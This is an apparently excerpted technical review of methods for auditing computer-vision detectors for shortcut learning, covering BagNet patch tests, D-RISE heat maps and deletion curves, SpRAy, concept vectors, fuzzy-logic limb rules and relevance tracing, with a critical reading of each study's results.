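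The search for shortcuts then had four steps:

1. Run the BagNet on the test images and keep the 1% of patches with the highest scores for "car".
2. Use the pixel labels to discard every patch that shows any part of a car. The remaining patches showed things like rubbish bins, kerbs and buildings.
3. Copy each remaining patch to 198 different positions in its own image, one position at a time. Use only images without a car that at least one of the two networks had classified correctly.
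4. Give the altered images to the black box and count how often its answer changes to "car".

The black box labelled 20% of these car-free images as containing a car, up from 10%. Pasting anything into a picture creates unnatural edges, so Rosenzweig and colleagues repeated the test with three kinds of control patch.

| Pasted patch | Positions, out of 198, where the black box's answer changed to "car" (mean) |
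|---|---|
| High-scoring patch | 20.6 |
| Random car-free patch with a middling score | 11.9 |
| High-scoring patch, replaced by its average colour | 8.0 |
| High-scoring patch, pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

The shuffled and averaged patches create edges but have little or no recognisable content. They produced between a quarter and two-fifths of the full effect, so most of the effect came from what the patches showed. The random patches, a tougher comparison, caused more than half as many errors as the high-scoring ones, so the BagNet's selection added an effect at only about 9 of the 198 positions. The BagNet helped to find weaknesses in the other network, but the gain over choosing patches at random was modest.

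A patch's position also mattered. Patches low in the image changed the black box's output most often, especially in the oncoming lane, and patches above street level had almost no effect. The BagNet alone could not have revealed this, because it scores a patch the same way wherever it appears. It also cannot reveal shortcuts that depend on the arrangement of objects that are far apart. The black box may have learned shortcuts that the BagNet did not, since the two networks share only their task and training images.

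An auditor could use this method on an outside supplier's detector without seeing inside the network, but would still need the detector's training data. For pedestrians, the auditor would train a BagNet to separate images with people from images without them, then paste patches of scenery onto images of an empty road and count the new boxes the detector draws. High-scoring patches might show bollards or tree trunks, but nobody can infer that from an experiment on cars.

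### Whether the person alone is enough

A detector could fail to find anyone without a visible torso and also mistake tree trunks for people, so passing one of these tests is little evidence that it would pass the other. The tests also reveal different dangers. In the study of cars, pasted patches caused false alarms but almost never made the black box overlook a real car. A false alarm from a pedestrian detector would make a vehicle brake when nobody is there. Hiding body parts makes a detector miss people, but only those who are partly hidden.

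Neither study tested whether detectors recognise a fully visible person in unusual surroundings, such as a driver standing beside a broken-down car on a motorway. The body-part experiments left the rest of the street visible, so a torso could receive a high score even if the detector recognised torsos only above a pavement.

The body-part method could cover this case if the auditor treated the surroundings as a seventh part, which would raise the number of combinations from 64 to 128. The most informative image would show the whole person and none of the original street. If the detector's confidence fell below its threshold in that image, the person alone would not have been enough for a detection. However, the objection about coverings is much more serious when noise fills the entire street. It would be better to replace the background with other real streets, including a motorway, and to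 paste the same person back into the original street as a control for the editing.

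## Whether heat maps reveal what a detector relies on

A heat map shows how much an explanation method attributes a detection to each pixel. Auditors don't have to choose which features to test in advance, as they do when they hide a pedestrian's torso, so the map could draw attention to a kerb or a lamp post that nobody had thought about. But a heat map is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it highlights the evidence the detector used, and an unfaithful map can look just as convincing.

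### Two ways to make a heat map

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the detection changes. It extends *RISE* (2018), a method for networks that classify whole images. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, applied a slightly simpler version to pedestrians:

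1. Crop the image around the detected pedestrian, with a margin on every side as large as the box itself.
2. Lay an 8 × 8 grid over the crop and switch each cell on or off at random, with equal probability. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the crop to get a mask.
3. Black out the parts of the crop where the mask is off, and run the detector on what remains.
4. Score the result by multiplying the new box's IoU with the original box by its confidence.
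5. Repeat this with 2,000 masks, then add the masks together, each weighted by its score.

If the detector returns several boxes for people, the highest score counts. For an image $x$ and original box $b_0$, the score is

$$f(x) = \max_{(b,s)} \text{IoU}(b, b_0)\, s,$$

where $b$ is a returned box and $s$ its confidence. The heat map is

$$S = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(R \odot M_i)\, M_i,$$

where $R$ is the crop, $M_i$ a mask, $N$ the number of masks, $p$ the probability that a cell is on, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. Each pixel is visible in about $Np$ masks, so its heat is roughly the average score when it is visible. Suppose the average is 0.40 for a pixel on the torso and 0.25 for one on a wall. The wall may still have contributed nothing, because even an irrelevant pixel gets the average score of all the masks.

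These maps are coarse because eight cells span three times the height of the box. For a pedestrian 80 pixels tall, each cell is 30 pixels high, while the head is only about 10. The method can therefore separate a person from the pavement, but it can hardly separate the head from the shoulders. It is also slow, taking Petsiuk and colleagues about 70 seconds per image with 5,000 masks for the detector YOLOv3 on a data-centre graphics processor.

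EigenCAM, the other method in Florez-Zela's audit, runs the detector once but needs access to its internal activations. It takes a late layer, which holds many numbers for each position in the image, and finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation between positions (the first principal component). Positions where this pattern is strong appear hot. The calculation does not depend on which box and category the auditor wants to explain, so the map may have little to do with a particular pedestrian.

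### Deleting the hottest pixels

Nobody has a true explanation to compare these maps with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. One common test, which Petsiuk and colleagues also used, is whether the map's hottest point falls on the object. This is a poor test for an auditor looking for shortcuts, because if a detector relied on the kerb, a faithful map would highlight the kerb and fail.

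Petsiuk and colleagues also replaced the detector's trained weights with random ones, and the maps became unintelligible, as they should. Earlier research had found that some popular methods produced almost the same maps after such a change, which means those maps depended mostly on the image. Passing this test rules out only the crudest kind of failure, in which the maps barely depend on what the detector has learned.

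A deletion curve is a stricter test. Florez-Zela took the measure from *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), which evaluates explanation methods for detectors. The test blackens the crop's pixels from the hottest down and records the detection score $f$ at each of 25 steps. If the map is faithful, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. Florez-Zela divided the area by the range of deletion, so a score that never fell would give an area equal to its starting value.

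Over 600 detections, the average area was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM. The average starting score was about 0.51, so during deletion the score averaged about 22% of its starting value with D-RISE and 69% with EigenCAM. However, D-RISE had an advantage because it builds its map by blackening pixels and recording $f$, which is also how the test works.

The preprint gives two values for the maximum fraction of the crop that Florez-Zela deleted, 0.5 in the text and 0.3 in the table of parameters. The pedestrian's box fills about a ninth of the crop. If a good map removes the box first and the score falls in a straight line to zero as the box disappears, the area under the score curve would be 11% of the starting score with a maximum of 0.5 and 19% with 0.3. The choice should not affect which of two maps does better in this simple case, but the absolute values are not safe to compare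 with those from another study until the author clears this up.

### Why confident detections seemed to have worse maps

Florez-Zela used these measures to test whether heat maps are equally faithful in different driving datasets. The study applied the same detector, YOLOv8s, to images from PIE and JAAD, two datasets recorded from moving cars. YOLOv8s is a small, fast model trained on everyday photographs, and neither driving dataset was used to train it.

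Florez-Zela divided the detected pedestrians in each dataset into three equal groups by the detector's confidence, then drew 100 from each group. The last column below shows the average area divided by the average starting score.

| Dataset and confidence group | Area under deletion curve | Starting score | Area as a share of starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.083 | 0.338 | 25% |
| PIE, middle | 0.125 | 0.577 | 22% |
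| PIE, high | 0.200 | 0.742 | 27% |
| JAAD, low | 0.039 | 0.229 | 17% |
| JAAD, middle | 0.063 | 0.434 | 15% |
| JAAD, high | 0.161 | 0.742 | 22% |

The area under the curve depends heavily on the detection's starting score. The larger areas for the most confident detections therefore don't by themselves show that those detections have the least faithful heat maps, or that the doubtful detections, which most need explaining, have the best ones. Suppose the scores of two detections fall in exactly the same proportion, so that each has an area of 0.2 after division by its starting score. If one starts at 0.30 and the other at 0.75, their raw areas are 0.06 and 0.15, which makes the second map look much worse although the two are equally good.

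This effect is clear in the rank correlation between the area and the starting score, which for D-RISE was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall. The correlation for EigenCAM was 0.74, so the problem probably comes from the deletion test and not from D-RISE. Dividing by the starting score removes most of the apparent trend, as the last column of the table shows. This division becomes unstable when the starting score is close to zero, so Florez-Zela did not rely on it and instead compared PIE and JAAD detections with similar starting scores.

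| Starting score | Area in PIE minus area in JAAD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.034 | 0.013 to 0.055 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.023 to 0.063 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.011 | −0.013 to 0.034 |

The three middle gaps remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In those ranges, a random PIE detection had a larger area than a random JAAD detection about 70% of the time. EigenCAM showed no significant gap in any range. Florez-Zela concludes that the faithfulness of D-RISE differs between driving environments, and recommends checking explanations in each environment before using them in a safety case.

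The recommendation is sensible, but the gaps may have causes other than the maps. When a detector can use one body part in place of another, its score stays high until both are removed, even if the map is perfect. PIE's pedestrians may have given the detector more spare evidence, for example because they were larger or less hidden. Florez-Zela names size, occlusion and lighting as possible further causes, and had too few detections to separate the effects of size and occlusion. A deletion curve is more reliable for comparing two maps of the same detection than for comparing maps of different people.

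Cropping also means that these maps explain a somewhat different detection from the one a car would act on. In PIE's low-confidence group, the detector's confidence on the full image was always below about 0.284, but the average starting score on the crop was 0.338, so the detector was evidently more confident when it saw the crop. The crop also removes scenery farther away, such as a crossing several metres to one side, so the map can't show whether the detector relied on it.

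Finally, the audit covers only pedestrians whom the detector found. Even with the confidence threshold at 0.001, the detector failed to match 1,614 of the 6,000 annotated people in PIE and 1,253 of the 6,000 in JAAD. Missed pedestrians matter most to a safety engineer. D-RISE could help, because Petsiuk and colleagues designed it to accept any target box, including one around a person the detector missed.

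This preprint tests explanations of one detector and does not search for artefacts. Even a perfect deletion score would be evidence only that the heat map shows what the detector relies on, which could still be the pavement.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether heat maps expose shortcuts by deliberately training a network to use a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding the same feature to other images switched its answer to that category more than 85% of the time. A clean network had to switch less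 than 10% of the time.

They then compared four kinds of heat map, all based on gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output. When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the maps highlighted it fairly well. But the maps often highlighted the tag for clean networks too. In the dog task, the researchers scored each map on its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for the network that ignored it, so an auditor could not have used a highlighted tag to tell which network relied on it.

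The blurred background was harder still, and all the methods performed poorly on it even when the researchers knew it was there. This matters for pedestrian detectors because some likely artefacts, such as camera noise or a colour cast, also have no clear location. A heat map shows which part of an image influences the detector, but not which property of that part matters. If a detector relies on dark, plain clothes, its map will highlight the torso, just as it would for a detector that recognises the torso's shape.

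The researchers imitated an unsuspecting auditor by comparing maps from the two networks on images without the planted signal. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the tag or the stripes, but their results support this less firmly than their wording suggests. For bone age, three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the networks, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. However, a real auditor rarely has a clean copy of the network for comparison, and nothing in those maps would point to a missing tag.

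The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a network that identifies dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. With heat maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been told about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, had been told about possible shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts, including the planted one, instead of heat maps.

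*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on shortcuts the user does not know about, and argues that some types may be effective. Both papers are several years old, and Adebayo and colleagues tested older kinds of heat map on image classifiers, so their results don't show how well D-RISE would work on a pedestrian detector.

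### Sorting heat maps by the thousand

One difficulty is that somebody has to inspect the heat map of an image that contains the artefact. If an artefact appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it. SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) instead makes a heat map for every image and groups similar maps together. One group might contain maps that highlight people and another maps that highlight a watermark. An auditor then needs to inspect only a few maps from each group.

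Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well this works when little data is available. They used five sets of images, each with two categories and one misleading cue:

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square was the real task, and the brightness of the background was the cue.
- **Smiling faces:** a watermark was usually bolder on one category.
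- **Blond hair:** the cue was gender.
- **Breast cancer tissue:** images from two hospitals had different colour casts.
- **Ovarian follicles:** growing follicles were usually larger, but size is not a valid criterion for growth. This was the only set in which the researchers left the natural correlation as it was.

Each of the first four sets had two versions, with 1,000 images per version for training and validation. The rarest combinations, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, had only eight training images and two validation images. In one version of the smiling task, the network was right on 94% of the validation images but on only 51% of a balanced test set. For its worst combination, it was right 7% of the time.

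SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. It was nearly perfect on the squares but failed completely on blond hair. In one version of the smiling task, only 20% of the images in one small group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most groups by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue would have reached the same result. Adebayo and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in individual heat maps, and sorting the maps did not remove it.

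In some of its failures, SpRAy still found patterns that an auditor would want to know about. In the tissue images, it separated out a few pictures with a black bar across them, all from one category, instead of grouping by colour cast. In the blond-hair images, it often grouped by background colour. The researchers had planted neither pattern, and they did not test whether the networks relied on either.

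### What repairs cost in labels

Delzer and Bender also compared five ways to repair the networks. Four of them require labels showing which images contain the misleading cue. The table averages the results over the five versions for which SpRAy gave usable labels. Accuracy is averaged over the four combinations of category and cue, so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

| Method | How it repairs the network | Accuracy with true cue labels | Accuracy with SpRAy labels |
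|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on a balanced set | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the internal activations | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | Adds edited images that expose the shortcut | 85.0% | Needs no cue labels |

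Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network's answer changes. A teacher then judges whether the true category has also changed. If only the watermark has changed, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. CFKD performed best on six of the nine versions, but it did not help on one version of the tissue images, and the researchers could not work out why.

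CFKD's lead is less impressive than it appears. It needs no cue labels, but it made four edited images for every original, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images for a set of 1,000. In the experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the misleading correlation. A developer who had such data could use it to train the final model. Two competing methods were also at a disadvantage. DFR had no fresh images for retraining, and Group DRO, which normally trains a network from the start, was used to repair one that was already trained. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, so a comparison by another team would be useful.

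Choosing the best settings was unreliable because, with two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some repaired networks looked excellent in validation but did badly on the test set.

The study covers only two-category classifiers with one known cue, so it can't show which repair would work best for a pedestrian detector. It does suggest that finding and labelling the cue often takes more work than the repair itself.

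### Using heat maps to choose experiments

Defenders of heat maps can accept most of these results. They see a map as a source of hypotheses, which an auditor then tests by changing the image. Heat maps have produced good hypotheses before. In a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and others, which Delzer and Bender cite, they showed that a network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, a shortcut nobody had planted. But the tag was small and visible, the kind of signal that heat maps showed best in the planted tests.

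Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors often used evidence outside the bounding box, such as ski poles when detecting skis or a tap when detecting a sink. A heat map alone can't show whether a detector needs this evidence, because it may use the poles when they are there but be able to detect the skis without them. Researchers can test this by removing the poles, for example, and checking whether the detector still finds the skis.

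An auditor of a pedestrian detector might notice that many D-RISE maps are hot along the kerb. The auditor would then replace the kerb with plain road in several hundred images, count the detections lost and gained, and compare the result with that of a control edit. If the edits made no difference, following up the maps would have wasted some of the auditor's time but done no harm. If many detections disappeared, the developer would have a reason to test the car on roads without kerbs, and the safety case could cite the edited images as evidence of the weakness.

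This defence works only for maps that look suspicious. When every map highlights the pedestrian, there is nothing to follow up, but the detector may still depend on the colour of the pedestrian's coat or on a cue absent from the inspected images. A safety case should therefore not use reassuring heat maps as evidence that a detector has no shortcuts.

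## Looking for body parts inside a trained network

Concept analysis can separate properties that a heat map cannot, such as the shape of a torso and the colour of the coat on it. The auditor picks a property that people have a name for, such as "leg", and tests whether the network's internal activations contain information about it. Much of this work on pedestrians comes from Gesina Schwalbe of the car supplier Continental and the University of Bamberg, partly through the KI Absicherung project.

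### Finding a leg in the activations

Each cell in a convolutional layer's output grid holds one number per channel. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, attached a very small model to such a layer. For each cell, it calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $a$ is the list of numbers in the cell, $w$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant and $p$ the estimated chance that the cell shows a leg. Suppose there are only three channels, with $a = (2, 0.5, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -2$. The sum is 1 and $p$ is 0.73, so with a threshold of 0.5 the cell counts as leg. Applying the same weights to every cell and enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives a mask that shows where the legs are.

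Training on images with labelled legs adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the detector unchanged. The model has to be simple because a large one could learn to recognise legs by itself. A weighted sum can succeed only if the layer's activations already largely separate legs from everything else.

Schwalbe measured success by the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and labelled masks, pooled over a set of images. An earlier method, Net2Vec, scored below 0.05 for parts of objects, a score that a mask covering the whole image can match. Changing the loss function and training settings raised the scores considerably.

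The weights $w$ form the concept vector. Moving a cell's activations in this direction raises the estimate for "leg". The cosine of the angle between two concept vectors measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Schwalbe trained vectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in Mask R-CNN, an object detector, and in AlexNet and VGG16, which classify photographs. The images came from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled joints.

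Hands were similar to arms and feet to legs, as anatomy would suggest, while eyes differed most from the rest. Some of the similarity between hands and arms comes from overlapping labels, because Schwalbe approximated hands by the wrist joint, where the arm labels also end.

### People near and far

Schwalbe also tested whether the networks represent a nearby leg differently from a distant one. If they do, an auditor has to check each distance separately.

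MS COCO does not record distances, so Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the labelled joints and standard body proportions. The "far" group contained people who would fill 20% to 38% of the image's height if fully visible, the "middle" group 38% to 71% and the "close" group 71% to 133%. Each body part had more than 10,000 training examples in each group.

Concept models trained on all sizes did about equally well on each size group, after allowing for the fact that errors lower IoU more on small objects. Models trained on one size group did no better on that group and sometimes worse. In the best layers, the vectors for single groups had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the vector for all sizes. Schwalbe concludes that the representation is mostly independent of size.

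"Mostly" is accurate because a cosine of 0.7 still allows an angle of 45 degrees, and the vectors for far people deviated most. The study also discarded very small people. A pedestrian 80 pixels tall in a high-definition frame fills at most 11% of its height, below the limit of 20%. The result is therefore encouraging for people close to the car, but it is not evidence about people at the distances where braking should begin.

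### Checking a rule about limbs

An auditor can compare the outputs of concept models attached to a network with the network's final output. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. If a layer's activations indicate an arm at some pixel but the detector reports no person there, the detector has probably missed someone.

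Both sides of this rule can be partly true, so the researchers used fuzzy logic, which allows any truth value from 0 to 1. In one version, "A or B" has the value $a + b - ab$, and "if A, then B" has the value $1 - a + ab$. Suppose the concept models give a pixel 0.6 for "arm" and 0.5 for "wrist", and the detector gives it 0.1 for "person". The value for "body part" is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. The rule's truth value is then 1 − 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.28, and the alarm score is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

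The researchers applied this to two detectors trained on MS COCO, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Their concept models found the body parts with the following IoU.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Leg | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Arm | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Ankle | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Wrist | 0.12 | 0.07 |

These scores are low, partly because the grids are coarse. If a labelled wrist is a circle 10 pixels across and a cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, marking exactly the right cell gives an IoU of only 0.31.

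For whole images, the researchers averaged the alarm score over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, roughly the size of a head, and took the highest average. They counted an image as faulty if the detector had missed at least half the pixels showing a person in such a window. A randomly chosen faulty image had a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen non-faulty one about 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 70% for EfficientDet, compared with 50% for guessing.

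The paper's claim that one rule uncovers a substantial share of detection errors is somewhat overstated. With one threshold, the alarms caught at least 98% of the images on which EfficientDet failed, and at least 60% of alarms were correct. But these scores are consistent with a detector that failed on nearly 60% of the images, and if so, raising an alarm on every image would do almost as well. A stricter threshold was more informative. At least 95% of its alarms were correct, though they caught only about a tenth of the images with failures.

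Fuzzy values helped mainly when the researchers left the alarm threshold at 0.5. For EfficientDet, using fuzzy values raised the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed faults, from 0.42 to 0.56. When each version used its best threshold, the difference almost vanished.

The rule may be most useful for choosing images to inspect. Among the images with the worst scores, Schwalbe and colleagues found cases where EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. They also found cases where Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people whom an obstacle visually cut in two. An auditor can test for both failures on many more images.

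The researchers also tried the reverse rule, that a detected person should have a body part, to find false positives. This rule would wrongly flag someone in a long rain cape whose face is turned away. They warn that anatomical assumptions in such rules could make safety guarantees unfair.

Neither rule would reveal that a detector recognises people by the pavement, as long as it finds them. The limb rule also raises no alarm if the detector misses a person and the concept models fail to find that person's limbs.

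### Why finding a concept is not enough

In every correct alarm under the limb rule, a layer contained enough information to locate a limb, but the detector still missed the person. Finding a concept in the activations therefore doesn't show that the detector uses it.

Suppose one channel responds to legs and another to pavement, and the later layers multiply the first by 0 and the second by 2. A concept model can find every leg from the first channel, even though only the pavement channel affects the detector's output.

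One remedy is to measure the output's sensitivity to the concept, as in TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that Kim and others introduced in 2018. It computes

$$S = v \cdot \nabla_a f(a),$$

where $v$ is the concept vector, $f$ the detector's score for "person" and $\nabla_a f(a)$ the gradient, which lists how much the score would change for a small increase in each activation. In the example, $v$ is (1, 0) for legs and the gradient is (0, 2), so the sensitivity is 0. For pavement, $v$ is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 2.

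A detector returns many boxes, so the calculation has to start from the score of one of them. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes how to choose that box even when the detector missed the pedestrian. The auditor marks where the person is and takes the raw box that best matches that location, before the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression remove it.

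However, sensitivity measures only the effect of very small changes, so it can be close to zero for legs when a visible head is already enough for a confident detection. The gradient can also change sharply with slight noise in the image. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image, especially in early layers, where they found it less stable.

The other remedy is to remove the concept from the activations and run the remaining layers again. If $v$ has length 1, the new activations are

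$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v.$$

If removing "leg" makes the detector miss the person, it probably depended on that information. P-ClArC, one of the repairs that Delzer and Bender compared, removes the direction of an unwanted cue in much the same way.

Removing one concept can damage another. If the vectors for "arm" and "hand" have a cosine of 0.6, removing "arm" also removes the part of "hand" that points the same way, leaving a vector 80% as long. Removal may also produce activations unlike those from any real image. A sensible control is to remove a random direction, scaled to change the activations by the same amount. If the detector misses as many people in this control as it did when "leg" was removed, those misses are not evidence that it relied on legs.

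### How stable concept vectors are

Both remedies depend on having the right vector. Mikriukov and colleagues trained the vector for each concept 15 times with different starting conditions and compared the results. For the detectors, they used heads, torsos and legs cut from MS COCO photographs and pasted onto random noise, with 80 training samples per concept.

Their stability score is the product of two measures. The first is the F1 score, which measures how well the vectors separate a concept from the others, and the second is the average cosine between vectors from different runs. They tested vectors with one weight per channel, which ignore where in the image the concept appears, and full vectors with a separate weight for every channel at every position. The table shows the results for SSD, one of their three detectors.

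| SSD layer | Channel vectors: F1 | Channel vectors: cosine | Full vectors: F1 | Full vectors: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st of 10 tested | 0.666 | 0.972 | 0.556 | 0.244 |
| 6th | 0.962 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.580 |
| 10th | 0.858 | 0.933 | 0.843 | 0.844 |

In the sixth layer, the full vectors recognised the concepts well, but vectors from two runs were typically about 55 degrees apart. With so many weights and only 80 samples, many different directions can separate the same examples. The sensitivity for the same detection might therefore be positive in one run and negative in the next.

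Channel vectors were more stable overall, and Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using them by default, with at least 40 to 60 samples per concept. An auditor should repeat the sensitivity calculation with several vectors and not rely on a result whose sign changes between them.

A stable vector can still represent the wrong thing. If all the sample photographs of legs also show pavement, every run may learn the same mixture of the two. Pasting body parts onto noise avoids this, but it makes the samples less like street scenes. The samples also came from people whose bounding boxes covered at least 20,000 pixels, about eight times the area of a pedestrian 80 pixels tall and 30 wide.

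### Tracing a detection to single channels

To use concept vectors, an auditor must first choose and label a concept. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) treat every channel as a possible concept, calculate how much it contributed to a detection, and only then try to name it.

The calculation starts with the class score of one box and passes it backwards through the network as "relevance". Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

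$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

If two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.9, they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. A channel's total relevance is the sum of the relevance at all its positions. The auditor can pass only that channel's relevance back to the pixels, which produces a heat map for a single concept. To name the concept, the auditor looks at the images in which the channel was most relevant.

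A channel's relevance is different from how strongly it is active. In a picture of several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin is active on all of them, but its relevance to one box should come mainly from the giraffe in that box. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two measures by setting channels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked. In all four networks they tested, the score fell faster when they ranked channels by relevance than by activation.

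They also measured how much each channel relies on the background. A channel's context score is the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object's box, averaged over many images. When the researchers replaced backgrounds with noise or plain colours, the relevance of channels with higher context scores tended to change more. The correlation was 0.80 for the detector YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6.

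The box around a pedestrian includes the pavement between and beside their legs, so evidence from the pavement counts as evidence from the person. Outlines that follow the body would give a better measure.

Both detectors were trained on MS COCO. In YOLOv6, the researchers found channels for kites, horses, beaches and splashing water that helped it detect people. The clearest experiment involved a frisbee detection to which channels for dogs were relevant. When the researchers edited the dog out of the photograph, YOLOv6 missed the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog, but made no significant difference in images without one.

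A 6% drop in the raw score is small. It would lower a score of 2 to 1.88, and the confidence from 88% to 87%, which matters only for detections close to the threshold. But in some images, setting three background channels to zero made the detector miss a surfboard.

Removing person channels affected surfboard detections more than removing surfboard channels affected person detections. Dreyer and colleagues expected this, because 97% of surfboards in the training data appeared with a person, while only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. People appear in so many settings in MS COCO that no single setting is a reliable cue for them. Driving data may differ, because a large majority of pedestrians may be on or near a pavement. An auditor of a driving dataset should therefore first count how often pedestrians appear with each feature of the scene, then test the channels for the most common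 ones.

The method still leaves people with many channels to inspect. In YOLOv6, about 18% of a layer's channels accounted for 80% of the relevance under the version of the calculation that concentrated it in the fewest channels. In a layer with 512 channels, that would be about 90 to examine and name.

### Shortcuts spread across neurons

A single channel may also detect several different features. Dreyer and colleagues found one that responded to waves in water around boats, folds in blankets and birds' feathers. Removing it to stop a detector from relying on water could harm the detector's ability to recognise birds.

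In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) studied to what extent networks separate shortcuts from useful features. In one task, recognising skin cancer, a coloured calibration patch appeared beside almost half of the benign lesions in the training data and none of the malignant ones. In the other, classifying birds, most water birds appeared in front of water and most land birds in front of land.

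The researchers made a heat map for each neuron near the end of the network and measured what share of the map's hottest area lay on the patch or background. They compared ResNet18, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and combines information from all of them in every layer.

| Task and network | Average share on the misleading feature | Accuracy for the worst-affected group |
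|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet18 | 0.40 | 37% |
| Skin lesions, ViT-B/16 | 0.23 | 16% |
| Birds, ResNet18 | 0.45 | 46% |
| Birds, ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 65% |

In ResNet18, some neurons focused almost entirely on the patch and others on the lesion. In the transformer, the hot areas were more spread out, and Le and colleagues could not find a clear set of neurons devoted to the shortcut. The transformer's neurons had lower average scores on skin lesions, but that doesn't mean it relied on the patch less. It recognised only 16% of cancers with a patch beside them, compared with ResNet18's 37%.

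The comparison also relies on heat maps, which may be less faithful for transformers, and covers only one network of each type. Still, it gives reason to doubt that an auditor could clear a transformer-based pedestrian detector because they found no "pavement neuron" in it.

Even in ResNet18, switching off the neurons most focused on the patch raised accuracy for the worst group only from 37% to 40%. Removing connections throughout the network did more, raising accuracy for cancers with a patch to 45%. But accuracy for cancers without one fell from 57% to 49%, so some of the removed connections had also helped to recognise cancer.

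Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised the worst group's accuracy to 71% but left the average neuron score almost unchanged, at 0.39. The activations still contained information about the patch, but the network used it differently. An auditor who checked only whether the activations contained the shortcut could wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

### Shortcuts inherited from pretraining

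Developers often build a detector on a backbone, a set of feature-extracting layers that somebody else has trained on a huge collection of images. The detector can therefore inherit a shortcut from the backbone instead of learning it from its own road images.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, demonstrated this with classifiers built on pretrained models. One classifier used PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images, to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. However, all the COVID-19 cases came from one of the two data sources, and within that source the classifier classified 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it. The researchers traced the similarity between PubMedCLIP's representations of COVID-19 images to written annotations on the scans.

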